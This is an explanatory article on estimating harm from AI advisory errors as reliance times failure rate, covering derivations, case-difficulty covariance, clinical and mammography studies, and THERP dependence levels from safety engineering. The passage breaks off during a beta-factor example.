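# Modelling harm from AI errors as reliance times failure rate: assumptions, validity and limits

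## What the model says and the terms it uses

Many AI systems give advice, such as a draft report, a suspicious patch marked on a scan or a proposed diagnosis, and a person decides what to do with it. The product model is a simple way to estimate how much harm the mistakes of such a system will cause. It assumes that a wrong output does harm only when somebody acts on it, so it multiplies how often the AI is wrong by how often people go along with it.

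Take an office where an AI drafts 1,000 reports and a reviewer signs each one off. Fifty of the drafts (5%) are wrong in some way that matters. The reviewer adopts the draft unchecked 40% of the time. If the reviewer is as likely to skip the check on a bad draft as on a good one, 40% of the 50 bad drafts go out as they are. That is 20 errors, or 2% of all the reports:

AI-caused error rate = r × f = 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02

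Here f is the AI failure rate and r is reliance. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, uses the same formula to simulate nurses working with AI advice, and states the assumption that bad advice causes a mistake in care only to the extent that the nurse follows it.

Twenty errors can cause very different amounts of harm, so an analyst who wants to estimate harm also includes s, the average severity of an error that gets through. Expected harm per report is then r × f × s. The EU AI Act similarly defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Suppose 19 of the 20 errors cost $50 each to fix and the other sends $20,000 to the wrong account. The total is $20,950, or about $21 per report, and nearly all of it comes from one mistake. A small sample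 of errors can easily miss that mistake, so the estimate of s may be very inaccurate even when the estimates of r and f are reliable.

### What counts as failure and what counts as reliance

The AI failure rate is the share of tasks on which the AI's output is wrong or omits something the task requires. This is easy to score for a classifier that answers yes or no, but harder for a language model. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's output is often partly correct, and that users may accept one part and reject another. Whether a draft report with the right conclusion and one wrong date counts as a failure depends on what the report is for, and whoever measures the rate has to decide this before counting.

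The failure rate also depends on the demand profile, the mix of easy and difficult cases that a system handles in a given setting. An AI that fails on 2% of routine cases and 20% of unusual ones has a failure rate of 5% if one case in six is unusual. In an office where half the cases are unusual, the same AI has a failure rate of 11%.

Reliance is the probability that a person adopts the AI's output in place of their own judgement. It describes behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) takes this distinction from John Lee and Katrina See, who defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence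 also affect what people do.

A questionnaire about trust cannot measure r, because people can rely on a system without trusting it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of AI incident reports, describes one such case. NarxCare is a tool that scores American patients for their risk of misusing opioids. Many states require doctors to consult it before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors afraid of losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, whether or not they trust them. Some definitions of reliance nevertheless include trust. IBM's *Over- or under-reliance risk for AI*, an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks, describes reliance as how much a person trusts a model's output and potentially acts on it.

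Behaviour is not simple to measure either. Many experiments use agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that agreement does not separate people who deferred to the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer who never looks at its output is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the two agree on at least 85% of cases without any reliance. Using that 85% as r in the formula would predict about 43 AI-caused errors in 1,000 reports, when the true number is zero.

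Two other measures avoid this by recording the person's own answer first. The switch fraction is how often people drop their initial answer for the AI's. The weight of advice, used for numerical answers, is how far people move from their first estimate toward the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 from the AI and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. But in many workplaces people never give an initial answer, and asking for one may change how they use the advice.

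Tajima's values of r are probably too high because they come largely from agreement rates in yes-or-no tasks, where two people answering by coin toss would agree half the time.

### Errors with and without the AI

The unaided error rate, h, is how often the person errs on the same tasks without the AI. It is needed to work out how many errors the AI induced, meaning human errors that would not have happened had the person worked without it. If the reviewer alone would have got 10% of the 20 reports with errors in the office example wrong, two would have gone wrong anyway and the AI induced 18 errors. The number is lower if the reviewer also tends to make errors on the drafts that the AI gets wrong.

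Over-reliance means adopting a wrong AI output in a single decision when one's own judgement would have been better. Some researchers apply the word to totals instead. Schoeffer and colleagues, for example, say people over-rely when they follow the AI more often than it is right. By that standard the reviewer, who follows a 95%-accurate AI only 40% of the time, is under-relying, but 20 bad drafts still go out. Overall r can therefore be low even when there are many single decisions with over-reliance, which is the kind that matters for harm.

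Errors of this kind take two forms. A commission error is acting on incorrect AI output, and an omission error is missing something because the AI did not flag it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), uses the same terms for errors that can result from automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions.

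Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an early experiment that measured both unaided and induced error. In it, 80 students flew simulated flights with 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Some students had an automated aid that announced the events, but it stayed silent on six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and the gauges could not. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six unannounced events. This is an unaided error rate of 3%, and the difference between the groups in missed events is induced error.

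Omission errors don't quite fit the definition of reliance. When an AI flags nothing, a person who relies on it assumes that nothing is wrong, but does nothing visible that an observer could count as acceptance. An office that logs how often staff click "accept" will see commission errors but miss omission errors.

### The four outcomes

On any task the AI is right or wrong, and the person follows or overrides it. Schoeffer and colleagues call the four combinations correct adherence, wrong adherence, correct overriding and wrong overriding. In the table below, "overrides" means the reviewer sets the draft aside and reaches an independent judgement, even if that judgement matches the draft.

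| | Reviewer follows the AI | Reviewer overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** (950) | 380 reports, no error | 570 reports, some with the reviewer's own errors |
| **AI wrong** (50) | 20 reports, all wrong: this is r × f | 30 reports, corrected unless the reviewer also errs |

The product r × f gives only the size of the bottom-left cell. In the yes-or-no tasks that Schoeffer and colleagues analyse, overriding a wrong answer automatically produces the right one. But a report can be wrong in many ways, so a reviewer who rejects a bad draft may write another bad one. If the reviewer's unaided error rate is 10% throughout, they make 57 errors on the 570 reports where the AI was right and 3 on the 30 where it was wrong. The product accounts for a quarter of the 80 wrong reports the office sends out.

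Tajima handles this with a second formula, r × f + (1 − r) × h in the notation used here. The plain product is the special case in which the clinician never errs alone. With a perfect AI, the plain product is zero, but Tajima's simulation still has an error rate of 8.6% for experienced clinicians on simple tasks, if their own judgement is right 80% of the time.

The product leaves out the reviewer's independent mistakes, which is reasonable when estimating what the AI's mistakes cause but not when estimating how safe the office is. It also leaves out the good the AI does in the top-left cell. The students in Skitka's study responded correctly to more of the 100 events with the flawed aid than without it (88.67 against 83.68), and weighing such gains against the errors the AI induces requires a net-benefit calculation that includes h.

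The same numbers give the influence of AI failure, t, which is the person's error rate when the AI is wrong minus their error rate when it is right. In the office, that is 23 out of 50 (46%) minus 57 out of 950 (6%), or 40 percentage points, which is exactly r. t equals r here only because the reviewer has the same reliance and the same unaided error rate on every report. Where those conditions are roughly true, t gives an estimate of reliance from outcomes, without anyone having to observe the reviewer at work.

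Even the value in the bottom-left cell can differ from the product of reliance and failure rate. Schoeffer and colleagues take an AI that is right on seven of ten recommendations and a person who follows seven of the ten. Multiplying puts wrong adherence at 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, which is the expected rate if the person cannot tell good recommendations from bad. But wrong adherence is zero if the person follows exactly the seven good recommendations and 30% if they follow all three bad ones, although reliance and failure rate are the same in both cases.

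### Why analysts use it

Despite these omissions, the formula's main attraction is that an analyst can estimate the two factors separately from existing data. Tajima took AI accuracy from published medical benchmarks and reliance from experiments in which laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates, and so produced error rates for nurses without testing any nurses. Engineers have long worked this way. Human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating the probability of human error in a given task and setting, has its own reference figures for this purpose. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) used such a source for operators' errors in an industrial plant, and took the AI's failure probabilities from an equipment database and expert opinion.

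Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a patient-monitoring experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. The researchers concluded that safety-critical organisations must evaluate an algorithm and its users together, including when the algorithm performs well, moderately well and badly. If they are right, the value of r for one system is a poor guide to its value for another.

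The formula also separates two kinds of remedy. Halving either f or r would cut the office's 20 errors to 10, but lowering f requires a better AI and lowering r requires better checking, which are usually jobs for different people with different budgets. Hoffmann similarly distinguishes AI failures from failures of human oversight, and warns that performance standards and testing can reduce AI failures without improving oversight. One of Hoffmann's cases involved both kinds of failure. A testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in an English exam that immigrants to the UK took for their visas. The software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree to invalidate a result, and they still did so for more than half of the flagged tests. A better classifier would have helped, and so would a reviewer who questioned why the software had flagged so many recordings.

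If nobody relies on an AI, the model predicts zero harm, however often the AI fails. This seems right for harm that comes about through human decisions, and it explains why a poor tool that everyone ignores can be less dangerous than a good one that everyone follows. The model does not cover an AI that acts on the world directly, with no person deciding.

How far to trust the product of reliance and failure rate depends on evidence about how people use AI. The product needs a covariance term if people rely on the AI less when it is wrong, as participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did when they adopted 77% of correct suggestions and 61% of incorrect ones. In Tajima's own fit, reliance rises by about two percentage points for every ten points of accuracy, which offsets a little of the benefit of a better AI. Harm can also arise when either factor is zero.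 Hoffmann uses "integration harm" for damage from systems that work as intended, such as Amazon's search engine, which ranked products carrying vaccine misinformation above accurate ones. If a doctor ignores a correct warning, reliance (r) is zero, but the patient may still come to harm.

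## Deriving the product from probability theory

The total of 80 wrong reports in the office example follows from a simple model of the reviewer. On each report, the reviewer copies the AI's draft with probability r and otherwise ignores it and judges alone, with error rate h.

If the draft is wrong, a reviewer who copies it is certain to err, and one who ignores it errs at the usual rate:

error rate when the AI is wrong = r + (1 − r)h

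If the draft is right, copying is safe, and the only errors come from the reports the reviewer judges alone:

error rate when the AI is right = (1 − r)h

The difference between the two rates is exactly r, which is why the influence of AI failure (t) equals reliance in this model. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by how often the AI is wrong and how often it is right:

total error rate = f × [r + (1 − r)h] + (1 − f) × (1 − r)h = rf + (1 − r)h

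This is Tajima's second formula, and with the office's values of r = 0.4, f = 0.05 and h = 0.10 it gives 8%.

Setting f to zero leaves (1 − r)h, which is 60 errors in 1,000 reports. So the product, 20 errors, is the number that would disappear if the office replaced its AI with a perfect one and the reviewer behaved as before. *When not to help* (2025), a model of when an AI should offer advice, has the same structure but assumes that the advice is free of errors. Its user either follows the AI and is right or decides alone, so the product is zero and only (1 − r)h remains.

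The derivation also suggests how to measure r. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own judgment, which avoids the problem with agreement rates. For a reviewer who copies at random, this probability is r.

### Errors caused and errors prevented

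A perfect AI is rarely the alternative, though. An office deciding whether to use the AI at all wants to compare it with the reviewer working alone, who makes h errors per report. The change is:

rf + (1 − r)h − h = r(f − h)

In the example this is 0.4 × (0.05 − 0.10) = −0.02. The reviewer makes 80 errors with the AI, 20 fewer than without it, even though the product gives 20 errors due to the AI. The sign depends only on whether the AI errs more often than the person. If the AI's failure rate were 20%, the reviewer would make 140 errors, 40 more than alone.

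An office that tried to minimise the product could therefore make things worse. Suppose the reviewer started copying every draft. The product would rise from 20 errors to 50, while the total fell from 80 to 50, because the AI is the more accurate of the two. For the reviewer in this model, more reliance on a better AI is always an improvement. (A real reviewer may be good at spotting bad drafts, in which case copying everything throws that skill away.)

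The net change combines errors that the AI induces with errors that it prevents. To separate them, let q be the share of reports on which the AI is wrong and the reviewer alone would have been wrong too. Copying the AI turns a right answer into a wrong one only on the other AI failures, and it rescues the reviewer only where the reviewer alone would have failed and the AI did not:

induced errors = r(f − q)

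prevented errors = r(h − q)

If the AI and the reviewer fail independently, q is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and the AI induces 18 errors per 1,000 reports and prevents 38. If every AI failure falls on a report that the reviewer would have got wrong anyway, q is 0.05, and the AI induces no errors and prevents 20. Both cases give a net 20 fewer errors, because q cancels out. The product is therefore an upper limit on induced errors, as long as reliance is the same on every report. The more the AI's and the reviewer's mistakes overlap, the further the true figure falls below that limit.

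Whether the induced errors matter separately from the net result depends partly on who is evaluating the AI. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, give an invented example in which clinicians use AI to read scans for cancer. Per 1,000 patients, the AI leads clinicians to miss 10 cancers they would have found alone and to find 25 they would have missed. It also causes 70 false alarms and prevents 90. In total, it causes 80 errors and prevents 115. Judged on health outcomes alone, the value of the service to the clinic more than doubles, from 0.18 to 0.40 on their scale. But a cancer missed because of the AI can lead to a review, a reprimand and a lawsuit. When Lehner and Yeo add a large penalty for such misses and an 80% chance that each one is discovered, the value drops to 0.15, below that of not using the AI.

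Lehner and Yeo give the real example of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In September 2023 a report found that its cars had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars in San Francisco. About a week later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car knocked the person into its path, and California withdrew the company's licence. They argue that the decision was based mainly on one error that a human driver would not have made, and that the overall safety record carried almost no weight. Nobody was relying on advice in that case, so the product model doesn't apply to it, but a hospital using AI advice could face the same reaction.

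Induced errors are also hard to count, because nobody can observe the same person deciding the same case both with and without the AI. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call such an error counterfactual harm and note that nobody can estimate its frequency from data without further assumptions. They study systems that give a person a short list of possible answers and require them to choose from it. If the list omits the right answer, the person has to get it wrong, which amounts to a reliance of 1. They assume that shortening a list never causes an error as long as the right answer stays on it. Under that assumption, an induced error occurs exactly when the person would have been right alone and the list omits the right answer, so unaided answers are enough to estimate how often this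 happens. The assumption is not testable, and a weaker version that experiments can test gives only upper and lower limits on the frequency.

The usual practical solution is to ask people for an answer, show them the AI's, and ask again. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected seven clinical studies that did this, most of them with simulated AI advice. They report how often each combination of right and wrong occurred, from which one can count the clinicians' changes of mind in each direction:

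| Study | Decisions | Right at first, wrong at the end | Wrong at first, right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 1,548 | 32 | 47 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 840 | 12 | 72 |
| Spinal X-rays | 288 | 21 | 48 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 5,149 | 128 | 380 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 4,480 | 71 | 187 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 4,336 | 156 | 226 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 10,580 | 713 | 1,072 |

Prevented errors outnumber induced ones in every study, but the ratio ranges from about 1.4 to 6. Looking only at the net reduction of 359 errors in the colorectal study would miss the 713 decisions that changed from right to wrong. Every changed answer is counted as an effect of the AI, although some people would have changed theirs on a second look anyway.

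Both formulas assume that a person either copies the AI or ignores it, but in practice many people weigh its evidence against their own. This can break the rule that a more accurate AI always helps. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model a worker who adds the AI's evidence to their own without noticing that some of it is the same. If both have learned from the same textbook, the worker counts the textbook twice and gives too little weight to their other evidence. If the worker gives the AI full weight, a more capable AI can lower accuracy once the worker already knows more than half of its evidence. Kong and colleagues estimate that the 643 people in one question-answering dataset gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, a more capable AI could lower accuracy only if the overlap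 exceeded roughly 86%.

### Why mammography needed a different model

So far f, r and h have been single numbers. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) worked out what happens when these values vary from case to case. They studied a breast cancer screening tool that marks suspicious features on mammograms (breast X-rays) so that the reader, usually a radiologist, does not overlook them. The reader then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. The paper's equations deal only with patients who have cancer, so the tool errs by not marking the cancer and the reader errs by not recalling the patient.

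The tool's designers intended readers to examine the films alone first and then check the marks for anything they had overlooked. On that account, the reader and the tool search in parallel, and the search fails only if both miss the cancer. After that the reader still has to judge the feature correctly. If all these failures are independent, then:

missed cancers = (tool misses × reader misses) + reader misjudges × (1 − tool misses × reader misses)

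Suppose the tool misses 10% of cancers, the reader overlooks 20%, and the reader misjudges 5% of the cancers that at least one of them finds. Both miss 2% of cancers, and the reader misjudges 5% of the remaining 98%, for a total failure rate of 6.9%. In this model the tool can only help to find cancers, and when it marks nothing, the reader does no worse than without it. The model therefore excludes omission errors caused by the tool.

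Strigini and colleagues rejected this model for several reasons. Readers may search differently when they know that a tool will search too, in which case the plentiful data on unaided readers would give the wrong values. The reader's and the tool's misses are also unlikely to be independent, because a faint cancer is hard for both to detect. Searching and judging may not be separate steps in a reader's mind, and the researchers did not know how to tell where one ends and the other begins. A reader may also judge a feature differently depending on whether the reader or the tool found it. Even readers who are told to look at the films first can look at the tool's marks at the same time, perhaps without realising it.

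Their alternative makes no assumption about what goes on in the reader's head. It needs only the tool's failure rate and the reader's error rate in two situations, when the tool has failed and when it has worked. The difference between the reader's two error rates is t. For any one type of case:

reader's error rate = e + f × t

Here, e is the reader's error rate when the tool is right. The second term is the product model with t in place of r. In the copying model, e is (1 − r)h and t is r, so the equation becomes rf + (1 − r)h again.

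### What happens when some cases are harder

The equation holds for each type of case separately. To get the error rate for a whole clinic, an analyst has to average over its demand profile, and the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. Strigini and colleagues write the result as:

total error rate = mean e + (mean f × mean t) + covariance of f and t

The covariance is the average of f × t over all cases minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if the tool tends to fail where a failure misleads the reader most, and negative if it tends to fail where the reader hardly needs it. If f or t is the same for every case, the covariance is zero and the product of the averages is exact.

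The idea comes from research on software reliability, where engineers had hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A model by Eckhardt and Lee explains why this happens even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, and another program is more likely to fail on it too.

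Littlewood and colleagues give a small invented example in which a program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average, with nearly all the failures on a few rare inputs. If all inputs were equally difficult, the chance that two independently written programs both fail would be 0.58% squared, or about 0.003%. The true chance is 0.37%, more than 100 times as high. Two programs are still better than one, but by much less than the multiplication implies.

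For two programs that come from the same development process, the extra term is a variance, so it can't be negative. A person and a machine are different enough that the covariance could be positive or negative. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering quiz questions with AI teammates, 45% of the questions were much harder for the people than for the AI and 11% were much harder for the AI. By subtraction, about 18% were hard for both. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues found strongly correlated errors in mammography, where the tool tended to miss the cancers that readers also missed without it.

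### The example of easy and difficult cancers

Strigini and colleagues illustrate the effect with two types of cancer, using invented values whose orders of magnitude they describe as realistic. The last column of the table below, t, is the difference between the two columns before it.

| | Share in the trial | Share in the field | Tool fails (f) | Reader errs when the tool is right (e) | Reader errs when the tool fails | t |
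|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy cases** | 80% | 90% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| **Difficult cases** | 20% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The reader misses 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.04, or 14.3%, of cancers on easy cases and 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.50, or 60.5%, on difficult ones. Weighting these by the shares in the table gives an overall miss rate of 0.235 in the trial and 0.189 in the field. The tool and the reader are the same in both settings, but the field has fewer difficult cases, so applying the trial's rate to ordinary practice would overestimate the misses by about a quarter.

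Across the field, the tool fails on 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.104 of cancers, and mean t is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.086. Multiplying these averages gives 0.009, or nine cancers per 1,000 missed because of the tool's failures. Calculating the two types separately and adding the results gives 0.9 × 0.07 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.023, or 23 per 1,000. The difference is the covariance, 0.014, which is larger than the product itself. An analyst who knew both averages exactly would still underestimate the effect of tool failures by a factor of about two and a half.

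Using the averages can also lead to choosing the wrong improvement. Strigini and colleagues consider two ways to improve the tool, each of which cuts its failure rate by a factor of ten on one type of case. Improving it on easy cases removes more failures, because easy cases are nine times as common in the field, and lowers mean f from 0.104 to 0.047. Improving it on difficult cases lowers mean f only to 0.067. With mean t held at 0.086, the first option would look better by the product of averages, with about five fewer missed cancers per 1,000, compared with three for the second.

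The full calculation reverses the ranking of the two tools. The tool that is better on easy cases lowers the field error rate from 0.189 to 0.187, preventing two missed cancers per 1,000, while the tool that is better on difficult cases lowers it to 0.171, preventing 18. Readers rarely need help with easy cases, so a tool's accuracy on those cases makes little difference to them.

A tool with the same average failure rate could cause far less harm if it failed on different cases. Suppose it failed on 11% of easy cancers and 5% of difficult ones. Mean f would still be 0.104, but its failures would lead to about six missed cancers per 1,000 instead of 23. The covariance would be slightly negative, so the product of averages, nine per 1,000, would now be an overestimate. This is why Strigini and colleagues suggest that a designer might accept a tool that performs worse on its own if it is good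 at the cases that readers find hard.

Improving the tool cannot reduce the error rate below the mean of e, which is 0.166 in the field. Readers in this example miss 166 of every 1,000 cancers even when the tool marks them all. Only better reading or a better response to the marks would reduce that number.

### Why the measured influence can exceed reliance

An analyst can estimate t from outcomes, but Strigini and colleagues warn that the estimate may not measure the tool's influence on the reader at all. If some cases in a group are hard for both the tool and the reader, the reader will err more often where the tool fails, even if they ignore it. Strigini and colleagues suggest treating t as a "coherence index", a measure of how closely the reader's errors follow the tool's.

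The copying model shows the size of the problem. When difficulty varies but reliance is the same on every case, the comparison gives:

measured t = r + (1 − r) × (h where the AI is wrong − h where the AI is right)

Suppose a reviewer never opens the AI's output. Half the cases are easy, and the AI and the reviewer each fail on 2% of them. On the other half, each fails 30% of the time. Within each half, their failures are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong on 160, and the reviewer errs on 28.3% of those, compared with 13.7% of the 840 that the AI gets right. Measured t is therefore 14.6 percentage points, although reliance is zero. Multiplying it by the AI's failure rate of 16% would wrongly attribute about 23 errors to reliance on the AI.

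The heart-trace study that Campagner and colleagues include shows the same thing in real decisions. The AI was wrong on 252 of the 840 decisions. Clinicians' final answers were wrong on 71% of those and 17% of the rest, so t is 0.54. But the clinicians had first answered before seeing the AI's advice, and those first answers were already wrong on 67% of the cases where the AI would fail and 29% of the others. So 38 of the 54 percentage points were there before the AI could have influenced anyone. Clinicians abandoned only 12 of the 83 correct first answers that the AI contradicted.

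Taking 0.54 as reliance gives a product of 0.54 × 0.30, or 136 errors in 840 decisions. Under the definition from Guo and colleagues, reliance is 32%, because clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 83 of the 256 cases where they disagreed with it. The product then gives 82 errors, which is closer but still well above the 12 errors actually induced. Most of the gap is due to overlap, because the clinician had already given a wrong answer on 169 of the AI's 252 failures. Excluding those cases lowers the estimate to 27. The rest of the gap is due to selective reliance, since clinicians switched to the AI in 41% of the disagreements where it was right and 14% of those where it was wrong.

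Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Beyond AI advice* that people can share an AI's mistakes without having seen them. They combined the answers of people and AI systems across ten datasets, from skin cancer to fake videos. When a person and the AI disagreed, a second person's answer settled the matter. Neither person had seen the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person agreed with the AI 53% of the time.

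If people rely on the AI equally on every case, the overall error rate is r times mean f plus (1 − r) times mean h, however closely the AI's errors coincide with the person's own. But when the same cases are hard for both, estimates of r based on comparing outcomes become unreliable, and the product overstates the induced errors. A covariance between f and t is a separate problem, which arises when the person relies on the AI more for some cases than for others.

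### What the product assumes

1. Reliance is unrelated to which cases the AI gets wrong. Overall r can stand in for reliance on wrong outputs only if people cannot tell them from right ones. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people adopted 34% of correct advice that contradicted them and 20% of incorrect advice, so a product based on their overall reliance would be too high. It would be too low in the mammography example, where readers depend most on the tool for the cancers it is likely to miss.

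2. Reliance stays fixed when the failure rate changes. Halving f halves the product only if people go on checking as carefully as before, and Strigini and colleagues expected some readers to become less attentive as a tool improved. They thought this less likely for missed cancers, because fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer and a reader would see too few misses to notice the improvement. Their equation is therefore a better guide to small changes in a tool than to large ones.

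3. The person's own skill is the same with the AI as without it. The derivation uses one value of h for the reviewer working alone and for the reviewer who has just set aside a draft. Strigini and colleagues point out that a person who has received wrong advice may not perform as they would have with no advice, and that a tool which readers have learned to ignore can still distract them. If the AI makes unaided judgement worse, the product misses the extra errors.

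4. A correct output does no harm. When the AI is right, the model allows only the errors that a person makes by ignoring it. In the colorectal study, though, clinicians moved from a right answer to a wrong one 173 times when the AI had agreed with their first answer. Some of these may be ordinary second thoughts, but the product counts none of them.

5. All errors are equally severe. An average severity, s, corrects for this only if the errors people adopt are typical of the errors the AI makes. If reviewers catch the absurd amounts and let the wrong dates through, the average over all AI errors will be too high. The penalties that Lehner and Yeo describe are a further complication, since the same missed cancer costs a clinic more if the AI caused it.

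6. One person makes one decision. If a second reviewer also copied 40% of drafts, independently of the first, only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05 of all reports would get past both as bad drafts that nobody had checked, or eight in 1,000. If both reviewers skip the same drafts, the number stays at 20. People's errors do tend to coincide: *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that when three of the most accurate tenth of forecasters answered the same question, all three were wrong 2.95% of the time, where independence predicts 0.15%. Forecasters on the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were also wrong together more often than forecasters on different teams.

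## How safety engineering treats dependence between person and machine

Nuclear power plants often have one operator do a job and another check it. Multiplying the two error rates usually gives far too low an estimate of how often a mistake survives, because the checker tends to miss the same errors as the first operator. The standard correction comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method of human reliability analysis. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out its rules for dependence in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the final version followed in 1983. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) point out in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* that analysts still cite the handbook's numbers, often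 for industries and technology very different from a 1983 control room.

### The five levels in THERP

An analyst starts with the probability of failing a task considered on its own, which corresponds to h. If the task before it has failed, the analyst picks one of five levels of dependence, and each level moves the error probability some fraction d of the way from h to certainty:

error rate after an earlier failure = h + d(1 − h)

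| Level of dependence | d | Error rate if h = 0.01 | Error rate if h = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.06 | 0.145 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.505 | 0.55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The expression h + d(1 − h) equals d + (1 − d)h, which is the office reviewer's error rate on a wrong draft, with d in place of r. After an earlier success, THERP lowers the error rate to (1 − d)h, which matches the reviewer's error rate on a correct draft. The copying model behind the product is therefore a THERP analysis in which the AI does the first task and the person does the second. Most of the handbook concerns pairs of human tasks, but Swain and Guttmann say the same range of dependence exists between an event in the system and a person's reaction to it.

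When dependence is high, the person's own skill has little effect on how often they miss the AI's failures. At d = 1/2, a reviewer who errs on 1 in 100 reports when working alone will err on 50.5% of the AI's failures, and one who errs on 1 in 1,000 will err on 50.05%. Lowering f or d therefore reduces the errors that come from the AI far more than hiring the better reviewer does.

Swain and Guttmann chose the values of d by judgement rather than measurement, rejecting scales whose results they did not believe. On a logarithmic scale, two tasks with error rates of 0.3% and low dependence would both fail only four times in 100,000, which seemed too rare for human beings. For two tasks with error rates of 1%, values of 25%, 50% and 75% made a double failure 25 times as likely under low dependence as under zero dependence, which seemed too large a jump. Values of roughly 5%, 15% and 50% gave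 results they found realistic. They called these values interim, doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem, and told analysts to use real data wherever they had any.

Swain and Guttmann gave THERP no dependence level between 1/2 and 1 because a value there would change the probability of a double failure very little, by less than a factor of two. An error of that size is tolerable in a plant analysis, where the other inputs are at least as uncertain. The gap is less convenient for AI, because measured reliance often falls within it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, for example, participants adopted 61% of incorrect suggestions. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, also object that THERP does not cover the range of possible dependence consistently.

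### How analysts choose a level

The handbook gives guidelines rather than strict rules for choosing a level of dependence. Dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time or space, when they concern the same equipment, and when the people doing them have similar training and status. An analyst who cannot decide between two levels should take the higher one.

Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with an income tax return. If someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again from the top, dependence between the two attempts is high. Adding from the bottom the second time makes it low, though not zero, because a 3 that looks like an 8 may mislead them both times. If they wait a day and start afresh, the two attempts are practically independent. But someone who misreads an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it again the next day, so dependence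 for that kind of error remains high or complete. A tax firm that receives a false but believable record of expenses depends on it completely, however good its accountants are.

On this view, a single reviewer can have several values of r at once. Suppose the AI's draft contains a wrong total, a doubtful interpretation and a figure from a document that the reviewer cannot open. Re-adding the numbers may catch the wrong total. The doubtful interpretation is harder to catch because the reviewer has already read the AI's version. The reviewer cannot check the figure against its source, so its d is 1. An overall rate of acceptance would average the three.

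The size of a mistake also affects whether people catch it. In another of the handbook's examples, a technician calibrates three instruments with test equipment that has a 1% chance of being set up wrongly. A faulty setup makes all three instruments appear to need adjustment. If the adjustments are small, Swain and Guttmann judge that the technician will make the first without suspicion but has a 90% chance of becoming suspicious at the second. If they are large, the chance of suspicion is 90% at the first and 99% at the second. The technician therefore miscalibrates all three instruments after 10% of small setup errors but only 0.1% of large ones. If small and large setup errors are equally common, all three instruments are miscalibrated about five times in 10,000, and 99% of those cases result from small errors. For AI advice, the same pattern would mean that r falls as errors become more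 obvious.

### Failures with a common cause

Hardware engineers use a similar correction for duplicated equipment. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) lists the beta factor among the models that risk analysts use for failures with a shared cause, such as a common design or the same maintenance. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that also disable its duplicate.

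Take two pumps that each fail with probability p = 0.01, either of which can do the job alone. If their failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If β is 0.1, one failure in ten takes out both pumps:

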